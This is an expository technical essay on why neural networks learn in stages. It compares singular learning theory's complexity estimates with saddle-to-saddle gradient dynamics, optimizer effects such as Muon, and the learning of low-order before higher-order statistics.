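The sampler behind these estimates has several settings, including its step size and the strength of the pull back toward the checkpoint. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a test that varied only these settings on the same trained model. The estimate changed systematically with the strength of the pull at every step size tested. Comparisons between estimates therefore require the same settings.

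Different experiments often need different sampler settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments, chosen to keep the sampler numerically stable. We therefore can't infer the relative complexity of the first gridworld policy and the first stage of the language model from their similar figures of 28 and 26.

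Keeping the settings fixed throughout a training run solves this problem but creates another, because settings that suit one checkpoint can fail at the next. When Chen and colleagues used fixed settings, the sampler sometimes moved from a high-loss solution into a nearby phase with lower loss. The average loss along its path was then lower than at the starting point, which gave a negative estimate. They got better results by choosing step sizes by hand for each group of solutions, with values spanning a hundredfold range. They also discarded any sampling run in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the solution. Even then, the estimates were 9.9 for the pentagon's variant and 9.0 for the hexagon, although the true value for both is 8.5.

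A more fundamental problem is that the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull still gives stable estimates, even though we might expect the sampler to keep moving downhill. They say that why this happens is an open problem. One possibility they raise is that the sampler measures the geometry of a function other than the loss, one that does have a critical point at the current parameters.

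The estimates may also describe a much wider neighborhood than λ does, since λ describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes very small. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues multiplied the average rise in loss by about 22, a figure based on the batch size of 100 rather than the size of the full dataset. An estimate of 50 then means that the loss around the checkpoint is on average 2.3 higher than at the checkpoint, about as much as the loss fell during all of LM1.

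Because the LLCs of deep linear networks are known, researchers can also use these networks to choose a sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) used them to compare sampling methods and found that samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter performed best. Elliott and colleagues used a sampler of this kind. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the known values to narrow down the sampler's settings as well. Neither approach guarantees that the same settings will work in a transformer.

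Without known values, researchers rely on signs that the sampler has settled. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the sampled loss has large spikes or doesn't level off, or if independent runs of the sampler level off at different values. The paper leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

Some of Hoogland and colleagues' results support the estimates. The sampler's batch size made almost no difference to them, and neither did the size of its dataset above a certain threshold. The large rises also recurred from one training run to the next. Small changes in the estimates are less reliable. In the regression network, estimates repeated with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.2, which is larger than the rise in the last stage. In the language model, the late estimates were so noisy that the researchers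 drew no conclusions from the finer detail of LM5.

### Could the prediction have failed?

A sharp drop in the loss without a rise in the estimated LLC would have counted against the prediction. Some experiments were more likely than others to produce such a result.

In the small autoencoder, measured complexity was likely from the start to rise as the loss fell. Ranking the 18 known kinds of solution by loss puts their estimated LLCs in almost exactly the reverse order, so almost any move to a lower-loss solution would have raised the estimate. The staircases there are therefore mainly evidence about the landscape, which has no known solution that is both accurate and simple. Comparing successive moves by accuracy gained per unit of complexity was a better test, because a sequence of moves could have lowered the loss at every step and still failed it.

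In stages LM3, LR3 and LR4 of the transformers' training, the estimated LLC fell while the loss was falling, so not every improvement adds complexity. Hoogland and colleagues did not treat this as a failure, because they were testing whether changes in the LLC, in either direction, coincide with changes in what the network does. These stages accounted for only about 4% of the total reduction in loss in each network, but in the regression network they took up more than half of the training steps.

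The gridworld experiment was the fairest test of the prediction. Elliott and colleagues derived the prediction from the theory, and nothing in the design ensured that the third policy would get a higher estimate than the second. The third policy is even simpler to describe in words, since "go to the cheese" is shorter than "go to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way". A lower estimate in phase 3 than in phase 2b would have been clear evidence against the prediction. The main reservation is that a policy with less regret has more room for its regret to rise when the sampler perturbs it, which could itself raise the estimate.

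None of these experiments tests whether the Bayesian mechanism causes the staircases. Chen and colleagues kept the number of training examples at 1,000, and no experiment varied it separately from the number of training steps. No one changed a network's complexity directly to see whether the order of learning changed, either, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. Complexity could rise with accuracy under many accounts of training, including some that don't involve a posterior.

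## Why would gradient descent learn simple solutions first?

Gradient descent can follow the same order without any posterior. In a network with several layers, a feature's growth rate depends on how large it already is, so a small early lead becomes a large one. One feature can be almost fully learned before the next is noticeable. This produces saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training spends a long time near one saddle, leaves it quickly, and slows again near another that allows a richer solution.

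### Exact learning curves in a linear network

A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because its weight matrices multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a deep linear network with two matrices learns.

They split the task into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s, a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix, measures how strongly the two go together. In a dataset of living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

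Let a be the strength of a mode in the network so far. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode develops independently. We can then treat it as a chain of two weights, p in the first layer and q in the second, with a = pq. The mode contributes ½(s − pq)² to the loss, so gradient descent changes p at a rate proportional to q(s − pq) and q at a rate proportional to p(s − pq). When p and q are equal, this gives

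τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The factor s − a is the part of the mode that the network has yet to learn. The factor a appears because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight. A mode near zero therefore grows exponentially, at rate 2s/τ, and levels off as it approaches s. Solving for the time at which the mode reaches a given size a from a starting value a₀ gives

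t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))].

At half height, a = s/2, this becomes (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Suppose τ = 1 and two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, both start at 0.001. The strong mode reaches half height at time ln(2,999)/6, or about 1.3, and the weak one at ln(999)/2, or about 3.5. When the strong mode is at half height, the weak one has reached only 0.014.

The starting value controls how clearly the stages separate:

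| Starting value of both modes | Strong mode (s = 3) at half height | Weak mode (s = 1) at half height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 |

The strong mode takes 0.73 units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its full height, and the weak mode takes 2.2, whatever the starting value. Smaller starting weights only lengthen the wait before each climb. From a start of 0.1, the two climbs overlap and the loss falls smoothly. From a start of one millionth, the loss drops from 5 to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode. It then falls only from 0.499 to 0.479 between t = 3.5 and t = 5, before the weak mode climbs.

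The order comes from multiplying the layers together. With a single weight matrix, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes would reach half height at the same time, t = 0.69.

The plateaus are saddles. When the strong mode is complete and the weak one is exactly zero, every gradient is zero, although increasing the weak mode would lower the loss. Saxe and colleagues point out that the only local minima in this landscape are the best solutions, so the network doesn't get stuck permanently. Each new mode adds one to the rank of the matrix that the network computes. The rank is the number of independent patterns the network uses, so a simple solution in this network is one of low rank.

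The formula can work even when its assumptions about the starting weights don't hold exactly. Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 items whose features followed a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both linear networks and networks with a tanh nonlinearity, though they warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

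Their formula also assumes full gradients, whereas SGD estimates each gradient from a few examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise in these estimates slows the learning of each mode but doesn't change the order. In a six-layer network, SGD still learned five modes from strongest to weakest.

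### Why large networks behave like small ones

Most networks aren't linear and have no modes in this sense. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a more general account based on units. Depending on the network, a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network slides over its input) or an attention head (a component that gathers information from other positions in the input).

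If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network can compute only what a network with one fewer neuron could. In a ReLU network, the same limit applies if one neuron's weights are a positive multiple of the other's, because that proportionality also persists. In a linear network, any exact linear dependence among the neurons persists. In many architectures, a neuron whose weights are all zero has a zero gradient and stays at zero. Each of these conditions defines an invariant set, a region of parameter space that gradient descent with very small steps never leaves once it is exactly inside.

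These sets contain the saddles. When a narrow network reaches its lowest possible loss, its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can copy this solution into a wider network and keep the gradient at zero, for example by splitting one neuron into two that together produce the same output. The wider network can usually lower the loss further by using its extra neuron for something else, so the copy is usually a saddle.

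Training never starts exactly inside an invariant set, but it can start close to one. Near a saddle, small deviations from the set grow at different speeds. If one grows much faster than the rest, the network gains a single effective unit. It then moves along the invariant set for networks with that many effective units until it nears the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues find two causes of this difference in speed.

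Linear networks learn simple solutions first because of the data. All the neurons' weights grow fastest along the strongest mode not yet learned, so they align and the neurons act as a single neuron. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the cause is the starting weights. Their growth resembles dv/dt = v², so larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.083, so an initial lead of 11% has grown to a factor of about twelve.

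A solution is therefore "simple" if it needs few units of the kind its architecture provides. A simple solution has low rank in a linear network, few kinks (places where the output bends) in a ReLU network, few kernels in a convolutional network, and few heads in an attention model. Simplicity depends on the architecture, so a function that needs one attention head might need many ReLU neurons.

Zhang and colleagues tested several consequences in simulations. When all the modes had equal strength, a linear network left its first saddle and learned everything at once, but linear self-attention still learned in stages. Adding neurons hardly changed a linear network's loss curve, whereas adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because with more heads the gaps between the largest starting values are smaller. In the ICLR conference version, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) add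 that stages caused by the data produce low-rank weights, while stages caused by the starting values produce sparse weights, with most units near zero.

These stages usually arise from small starting weights, but they can also arise in a linear network with large starting weights of low rank, which also begins near an invariant set. In the simulations, this network's loss fell quickly at first and then reached plateaus. Large random starting weights are far from all such sets and generally produce no stages. In the extreme case, called lazy training, the weights barely move, and some researchers explain grokking as a late exit from this regime.

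The mechanism also has exceptions. With small starting weights, a two-layer tanh network behaves at first like a linear one, and its neurons' weights become roughly proportional to each other. But tanh neurons with proportional weights generally don't form an invariant set, so the network has no such path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues show that the saddles and invariant sets exist in deep networks, but they analyze the motion between saddles only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights.

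### How long a plateau lasts

In the linear network, the length of a plateau depends on the strength of the next mode. For other targets, it can depend on how many inputs the network must combine before the loss falls. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this with a quantity called the leap.

Suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and two possible targets that each depend on only four of them: the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄. A target's leap is the largest number of inputs that any term adds to those in earlier terms, when the terms are ordered to make that largest number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 because each term adds one new input, while the product has leap 4 because its only term introduces all four together.

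Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at every step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. With d = 100 inputs, the staircase would need on the order of a hundred steps and the product a million. At the start, the gradient toward the product's four relevant inputs is only about d^(−3/2), or 0.001. In the staircase, the term z₁ gives a clear signal immediately, and once the network has learned z₁, the second term makes z₂ easy to learn.

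In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons learned a target with 100 inputs and four nested products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. It learned the products in that order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, in line with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The proof covers only two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs, a restricted family of targets and a modified form of SGD, and it establishes the saddle-to-saddle path only when the leaps grow as training proceeds.

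The leap is a property of the whole target, so how soon a network learns one part depends on the other parts. Learning an easy feature can make a hard one faster to learn. For example, a product of eight inputs takes about d⁷ steps to learn by itself, but if the target also includes the product of the first four, learning both takes about d³ steps.

### Deep networks with nonlinearities

For deep nonlinear networks, the best-understood part of training is the escape from the first saddle, where all weights are zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves that along the direction in which the loss falls fastest from this saddle, the weight matrices in the later layers are close to rank one, and that the approximation improves with depth.

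The early layers can be more complex. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points on a circle, where neighboring points pull the output in opposite directions. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank-one weights has a speed of 0.414, but a first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. Wider networks found the faster escape more often. When Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on images of handwritten digits, one large singular value appeared in every layer after the first escape, and a second appeared toward the end of training. This fits a gradual rise in rank, but they state the rule for later saddles only as a conjecture.

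Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied later saddles where the weights into and out of some neurons are zero. They proved that, in networks whose output scales as a power of their weights, training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time. They also proved that the small weights stay small during this time but turn toward particular directions. In their experiments, a new group of neurons then became active and the network approached another saddle of the same kind. Nobody has proved that a deep nonlinear network moves from saddle to saddle in this way throughout training.

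Features can also leave a saddle together. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyzes networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output. Even when the target contains several features, they all begin to grow at once, in fixed proportions. This agrees with the linear theory, because a smooth network is almost linear near zero, and a linear network with one output has only one mode to learn.

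Rawal and DeWeese also calculated the length of the first plateau when only some layers start with small weights, of size ε. With one such layer, the length doesn't depend on ε. With two, it grows like log(1/ε), as in Saxe and colleagues' formula. With r ≥ 3, it grows like ε^(−(r − 2)), so if four layers start small, making their weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred times longer. The result requires some correlation between the target and the individual inputs, so it doesn't cover targets like z₁z₂z₃z₄.

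### What is the complexity of a saddle?

To compare this order with the Bayesian one, we would like to know λ at each plateau. But the plateaus are saddles, and λ is defined only at a local minimum. Near a saddle, many parameters have lower loss than the saddle, so they satisfy any tolerance ε.

The problem appears even with a single mode of strength 1, where the loss is ½(1 − pq)² and the point p = q = 0 is a saddle with a loss of ½. Near the saddle, the loss is below ½ wherever p and q have the same sign, which is half of the surrounding area, so the volume never falls below that half, however small the tolerance.

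Levine poses the open problem of finding the right local measure of complexity for the saddles of a deep linear network, calculating it at each saddle, and proving or refuting that it rises as the loss falls. One candidate is a two-sided volume, which includes only nearby parameters whose loss is within ε above or below the saddle's.

In the example, that condition is close to |pq| ≤ ε, and the area where it holds shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where pq = 1, the exponent is ½, so this candidate falls as the loss falls. In larger networks, it can't rise steadily with each mode learned. Around any saddle, the loss equals the saddle's value along a whole surface, and the volume close to a surface shrinks no faster than ε. The exponent is therefore at most 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned.

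Levine suggests running the usual LLC estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check, since the estimator returns a number at any parameter setting. But it isn't clear what that number measures, and the same is true of estimates from transformers in the middle of training.

### Growth rate against loss saved

We can avoid the problem in the linear case by comparing separate networks with zero, one and two hidden neurons. Each network's best solution is a true minimum. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a network with r hidden neurons can produce any matrix of rank r or less. These matrices have r(20 − r) degrees of freedom, and λ is half that number, so it is 0, 9.5 and 18 for the three networks.

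Suppose the modes again have strengths 3 and 1, and each output contains noise with a standard deviation of 10. The strong mode then lowers the loss by 0.045 per example and the weak one by 0.005. Ignoring constant terms, the formula for the critical sample size implies that a Bayesian learner adds the strong mode near n = 1,550 and the weak one near n = 16,500.

Gradient descent and the posterior both pick up the strong mode first, but for different reasons. In gradient descent, the order depends on how fast each mode grows from the starting weights, and the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/s. In the posterior, the order depends on how much each mode reduces the loss per unit of λ, and the sample size needed is roughly proportional to 1/s². In the example, the weak mode takes 2.6 times as long as the strong one to learn by gradient descent, but needs about 11 times as much data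 to appear in the posterior. Smaller starting weights would delay both modes in training without affecting the posterior. If the outputs were noisier, both modes would need more data to appear in the posterior, but training with unlimited data and full gradients would be unchanged.

The two orders can also differ. Suppose input A has variance 4 and its output has slope 1, while input B has variance 1 and its output has slope 3. The growth rate is proportional to the variance times the slope, which is 4 for A and 3 for B. From a start of 0.001, gradient descent brings A to half height at t = 0.86 and B at t = 1.33. But learning each one reduces the squared error by half the variance times the slope squared, which is 2 for A and 4.5 for B. Either one alone adds the same λ, so the posterior favors B first.

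We can detect this kind of disagreement. If a network learned A and then B, its second move would gain more accuracy per unit of complexity than its first, so it would fail the test that Chen and colleagues' autoencoder passed.

The accounts differ much more on products of inputs. Abbe and colleagues note that the staircase and the single product of four inputs are about equally easy to represent and need similar amounts of data in principle. The two differ in how much computation it takes to find them. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four inputs out of 100. A Bayesian learner that gave each choice equal prior weight could usually identify the right one from about 30 examples, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. A real network's prior would be less convenient, but the posterior still compares all solutions at once, however hard they are to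 reach. SGD has to find a path to the right product, which takes on the order of a million steps.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study the same kind of target, a product of k inputs out of D. Once the relevant inputs are known, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough, however large D is. A network that has to discover those inputs from noisy gradients needs either a much more varied set of neurons or much more precise gradients, and the requirement grows as a power of D. A solution that is simple to express can therefore be slow to learn, so learning such a target late isn't evidence that the solution has a large λ.

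The noise in SGD doesn't turn it into a Bayesian sampler either. A standard sampler adds noise of the same size in every direction throughout training. Corlouer and colleagues show that in a deep linear network, the SGD noise along a mode peaks while the network is learning that mode. If the labels are noiseless, the SGD noise then fades to zero, so SGD settles on a single value for each mode instead of spreading over a range as a posterior would. With noisy labels, the final distribution is closer in form to a posterior.

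### Does the order depend on the optimizer?

For a given network, prior and dataset, a solution's free energy doesn't depend on the optimizer, but growth rates do. Changing the optimizer can therefore separate the two accounts. Recent work on Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, makes this possible.

Muon takes the gradient of each weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1. This keeps the gradient's directions but discards their relative sizes. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyzed a simplified version without momentum. In a two-layer linear network, this version grows all modes at the same speed and avoids the saddles. Weak modes finish first because they have less far to grow. For modes of strength 3 and 1 that start at 0.001, the weaker one finishes in 57% of the time the stronger one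 takes. In linear attention, the simplified Muon trains all the heads together, whereas gradient descent would train them one at a time.

This is strong evidence that the loss landscape alone does not determine the order. Under the posterior, the strong mode still comes first, but training completes the modes in the opposite order.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether losing the order affects what a network learns. In one task, a linear network received numbers from seven sources and sent results to seven destinations, and the correct rule was the same for every pairing. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD learned one shared rule and applied it correctly to the unseen pairings. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on most of the others, and its shared layer had a much higher rank.

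They found something similar in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, but not with the full Muon optimizer, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2. Presenting the data in stages did not help Muon, but making the network learn its weights in stages did, which suggests that learning in stages itself contributes to generalization. These are small tasks built to have a hidden shared structure, and the results may not carry over to large models.

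Learning strong features first can also be harmful. In a third experiment, a convolutional network classified handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better on those images because SGD relied mostly on the pixel.

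Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that Muon learns modes at equal speeds only when gradients are exact, and that small batches restore the usual order. For a single mode, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient. With an exact gradient, a gap of 0.1 between the current and target strength therefore produces the same push as a gap of 0.3. If the gradient contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average push is again nearly proportional to the gradient, at 0.08 for the smaller gap and 0.24 for the larger one.

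Jacobs and Burkholz derive the resulting equation for two layers. After time is rescaled, a mode grows at a rate of √a · (s − a). Modes of strength 3 and 1 that start at 0.001 reach half their final height at times of about 1.0 and 1.7. The stronger mode is still first, but the gap is smaller than under gradient descent, and it widens with more layers. They assume noise of equal size in every direction, and their simulations with real small batches show longer delays than the equation predicts. They also report that smaller batches give internal representations of lower effective rank in vision transformers and language models.

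The free energy formula does not include batch size or the choice of optimizer. Predicting which features a given training run will learn first therefore requires knowing both, along with the scale of the starting weights.

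## Do networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones?

Researchers have also looked for an order of learning that holds across many networks and training setups. The main candidate is the distributional simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on statistics that involve few variables before relying on those that involve many.

### Orders of statistics

Suppose a network must sort images of three pixels, each black or white, into two classes. If one class is brighter on average, the class means differ. This is a first-order difference, and the network can use each pixel separately. If each pixel is equally bright on average in both classes, but the first two pixels usually match in one class and usually differ in the other, the covariances differ. This is a second-order difference, and the network has to use pairs of pixels.

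Suppose three-pixel images in one class always have an even number of black pixels, and those in the other always have an odd number. In both classes, every pixel is white half the time and every pair of pixels matches half the time. The classes differ only when all three pixels are considered together.

Statisticians describe these differences with cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. Higher cumulants measure whatever structure among three or more variables the lower orders don't account for. In a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every cumulant above the second is zero, so a Gaussian fitted to a dataset keeps the data's mean and covariance and drops the higher-order structure.

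For text, first-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, second-order statistics are the frequencies of token pairs, and so on for longer sequences (a sequence of n tokens is an n-gram). Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, prove that this matches the definition for images. They represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is. The product of the entry for "the" in position 1 and the entry for "dog" in position 2 is 1 only when the text begins "the dog", so its average is the frequency of that pair.

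### Training on copies of a dataset

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones, and tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made "clones" of the training set that kept only some of its statistics. They trained one ResNet18 on the real images and one on each clone, and tested all of them on real images. As long as a network trained on a clone is as accurate as the one trained on real images, the statistics missing from the clone are not improving the latter's accuracy.

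| Clone | What it keeps | Steps before its accuracy falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one Gaussian per class | Means and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | Means, covariances and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model (cifar5m) | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

The first row isolates the first two orders. The other rows don't isolate the third or fourth, because no distribution has a nonzero third or fourth cumulant and zeros at every higher order. They support only the looser claim that the network uses finer detail as training continues.

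The same ordering appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained to classify ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. That network's starting weights were large and strongly correlated, so the ordering, unlike many of the staged learning curves in linear networks, doesn't require small random starting weights.

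Refinetti and colleagues could follow the process exactly in a single neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. At first the line depends only on the difference between the class means. It then rotates to account for the covariances, and finally the fourth cumulant turns it toward the best position. The line stays straight throughout, and only the information that sets its direction becomes more complex.

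Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, show the same pattern without class labels. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on real images.

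### Editing the images instead

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training networks only on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. If a network uses only low-order statistics, giving an image the low-order statistics of another class should change the network's prediction, and removing the higher-order statistics should not reduce its accuracy.

For the first test, they edited all images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class, while changing the images as little as possible. With a single pixel, this means shifting and stretching its values. If the pixel has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in the original class, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 in the target class, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.8. The edited image often still looks like the original object to a person.

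If such edits had no effect, a well-trained network would almost never choose the target class. Random guessing would choose it 10% of the time. Every network tested chose it substantially more often than that at some point in training. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, peaked at over 40% after about 1,000 steps.

The second test used generated images that matched the chosen low-order statistics of each class and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real images.

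Networks later lost much of this ability. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below 10%. The decline was small for handwritten digits, whose means and covariances are enough to generate recognizable digits. Network size made very little difference to any of these curves. So on most datasets, further training changes a network's answers where higher-order rules conflict with its early ones, rather than simply adding new rules to the old.

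### An argument from the Taylor series

Belrose and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this order. Write the loss as a function ℓ(x) of the input x and expand it around the average input μ. For a single input variable, the average loss is

ℓ(μ) + ½ ℓ″(μ) × variance + ⅙ ℓ‴(μ) × third central moment + …

Each term multiplies a statistic of the data by a derivative of the loss. The coefficients shrink factorially, and for inputs between 0 and 1 the moments shrink too. If x is spread evenly over that range, its variance is 1/12 and its fourth central moment is 1/80. Multiplying these by the coefficients ½ and 1/24 gives a second-order term of 1/24 times its derivative and a fourth-order term of 1/1,920 times its derivative. The low-order terms should therefore dominate early in training. As the network adapts to the data, the derivatives come to match the moments, and Belrose and colleagues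 suppose that the second-order term becomes important first, then the third, and so on.

The argument assumes that the loss is smooth enough for the series to converge, which is only approximately true of a ReLU network, and that the higher derivatives are well-behaved at the start. With many inputs, the number of terms also grows quickly with order. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. Belrose and colleagues expect the shrinking moments to roughly offset this growth if the inputs are independent, but neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. They present the argument as an intuition, and its last step is an unproven assumption about training.

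### From single tokens to longer sequences

Belrose and colleagues generated random text that matched the Pythia training data only in its single-token or token-pair frequencies. They measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on this text at many points in training. The loss reached a minimum between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the single-token text than for the pair text. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models' predictions had come to depend on structure that the random text lacked.

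In the larger models the loss then fell again, which did not happen with images. These models had probably learned to pick up the statistics of a text while reading it. After step 8,000, the largest model's loss on text with matching pair frequencies fell from the beginning of a sequence to its end, as this explanation predicts.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used real sentences instead. At 1,418 checkpoints, they compared the probabilities that models gave to words with the words' n-gram probabilities. The models included transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. In all of them, the correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for word pairs, and then for longer sequences. The correlation for shorter sequences later fell, and fell further in larger models.

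These stages overlap. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that Pythia's correlations with pair and triple probabilities both peak around step 1,000. Both peaks come later than the lows Belrose and colleagues found, so the timing depends partly on how one measures it.

### Grammars with known statistics

For natural text, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach from pairs alone. Two studies from November 2026 avoid this problem by training transformers on artificial grammars whose statistics can be calculated.

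Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, generated four-token sentences in which a root symbol produces two hidden symbols and each hidden symbol produces two tokens. The transformer had to predict the fourth token from the other three. The third token is the most direct clue because it comes from the same hidden symbol as the fourth. The first two tokens are connected to the fourth only through the root.

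In a dense grammar, where each symbol can expand in many ways, the loss first fell to exactly the level achievable from the third token alone. It stayed there while the training time grew roughly a thousandfold, then fell to the level achievable from all three tokens. The time to the first drop grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, and the time to the second grew in proportion to V³.

In a sparse grammar, where each symbol has only a few likely expansions, the plateau disappeared. The transformer learned to use all three tokens together, even though the first two contributed relatively more information than in the dense grammar. The time this took grew roughly as √V. Two statistics can therefore differ in order without being learned in separate stages.

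The optimizer also affects these times. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the V and √V scalings with a simple table of token pairs trained by Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. Plain SGD on the same table would take time proportional to V² for the dense grammar and V for the sparse one. They have not yet derived the scaling for the V³ stage.

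*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used three-level grammars in which each symbol can expand into either two or three others. These grammars are ambiguous because the same three final tokens can come from one three-way expansion or from a two-way expansion that happens to follow the right token. A transformer predicted the last token of each sentence, and Parley tested it on sentences made only of three-way expansions.

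With eight symbols per level, Parley's formulas give a loss of about 1.21 at the first plateau, where the transformer uses the last three tokens but can't tell which kind of expansion produced them. At the next plateau, with a loss of about 0.69, it still predicts from those tokens, but it has learned to identify the hidden symbol behind the three tokens before them, which lets it recognize when the three-way rule applies. The loss then drops twice more as the transformer learns to use the rules of two levels and then of all three.

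Parley checked this account by training simple classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the transformer's internal activity. Each symbol became readable at the stage that requires it. The drop from 1.21 to 0.69 doesn't fit neatly into a sequence of ever longer n-grams, because the transformer improves by learning when to apply a statistic it already has. Parley leaves open how the length of each stage depends on the grammar's size.

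### Evidence in the data against ease of search

A Bayesian learner would probably learn n-grams in the same order. For a vocabulary of V tokens, a table that predicts each token from the previous one needs V(V − 1) free probabilities, while a table that uses the previous two needs V²(V − 1). With 1,000 tokens, that is about a million versus a billion. The larger table is more accurate but far more complex, so the learner should prefer it only with more data. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the estimated LLC rose as the model learned pairs and then longer sequences. It is therefore hard to distinguish the Bayesian explanation from one based on training using ordinary text.

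Refinetti and colleagues trained their single neuron on fixed datasets of different sizes. With few examples, it did equally well whether they came from the real distribution or from its Gaussian clone. With more examples, training on the real data gave better results. The loss–complexity tradeoff can't have produced this order, although it resembles the Bayesian prediction, because a single neuron of this kind is a regular model and λ therefore has the same value at every solution.

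A sharper test needs data in which higher-order structure is no more complex than low-order structure. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied such a case, the spiked cumulant model, in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*. One class is Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The other is identical except along one hidden direction, the "spike", where the values are not Gaussian. The model rescales these values so that the two classes have exactly the same mean and covariance. The classes first differ in their fourth cumulant.

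If we knew the direction, a modest number of examples would reveal the difference, but finding the direction is difficult. If each of its coordinates is +1 or −1, there are 2^d candidates. Identifying the right one takes evidence totaling d log 2, so the number of examples needed should grow in proportion to d. Székely and colleagues proved that a number growing more slowly than d can't be enough, even with unlimited computation. In small simulations that tried every direction, the success rate rose steeply once the number of examples reached about d.

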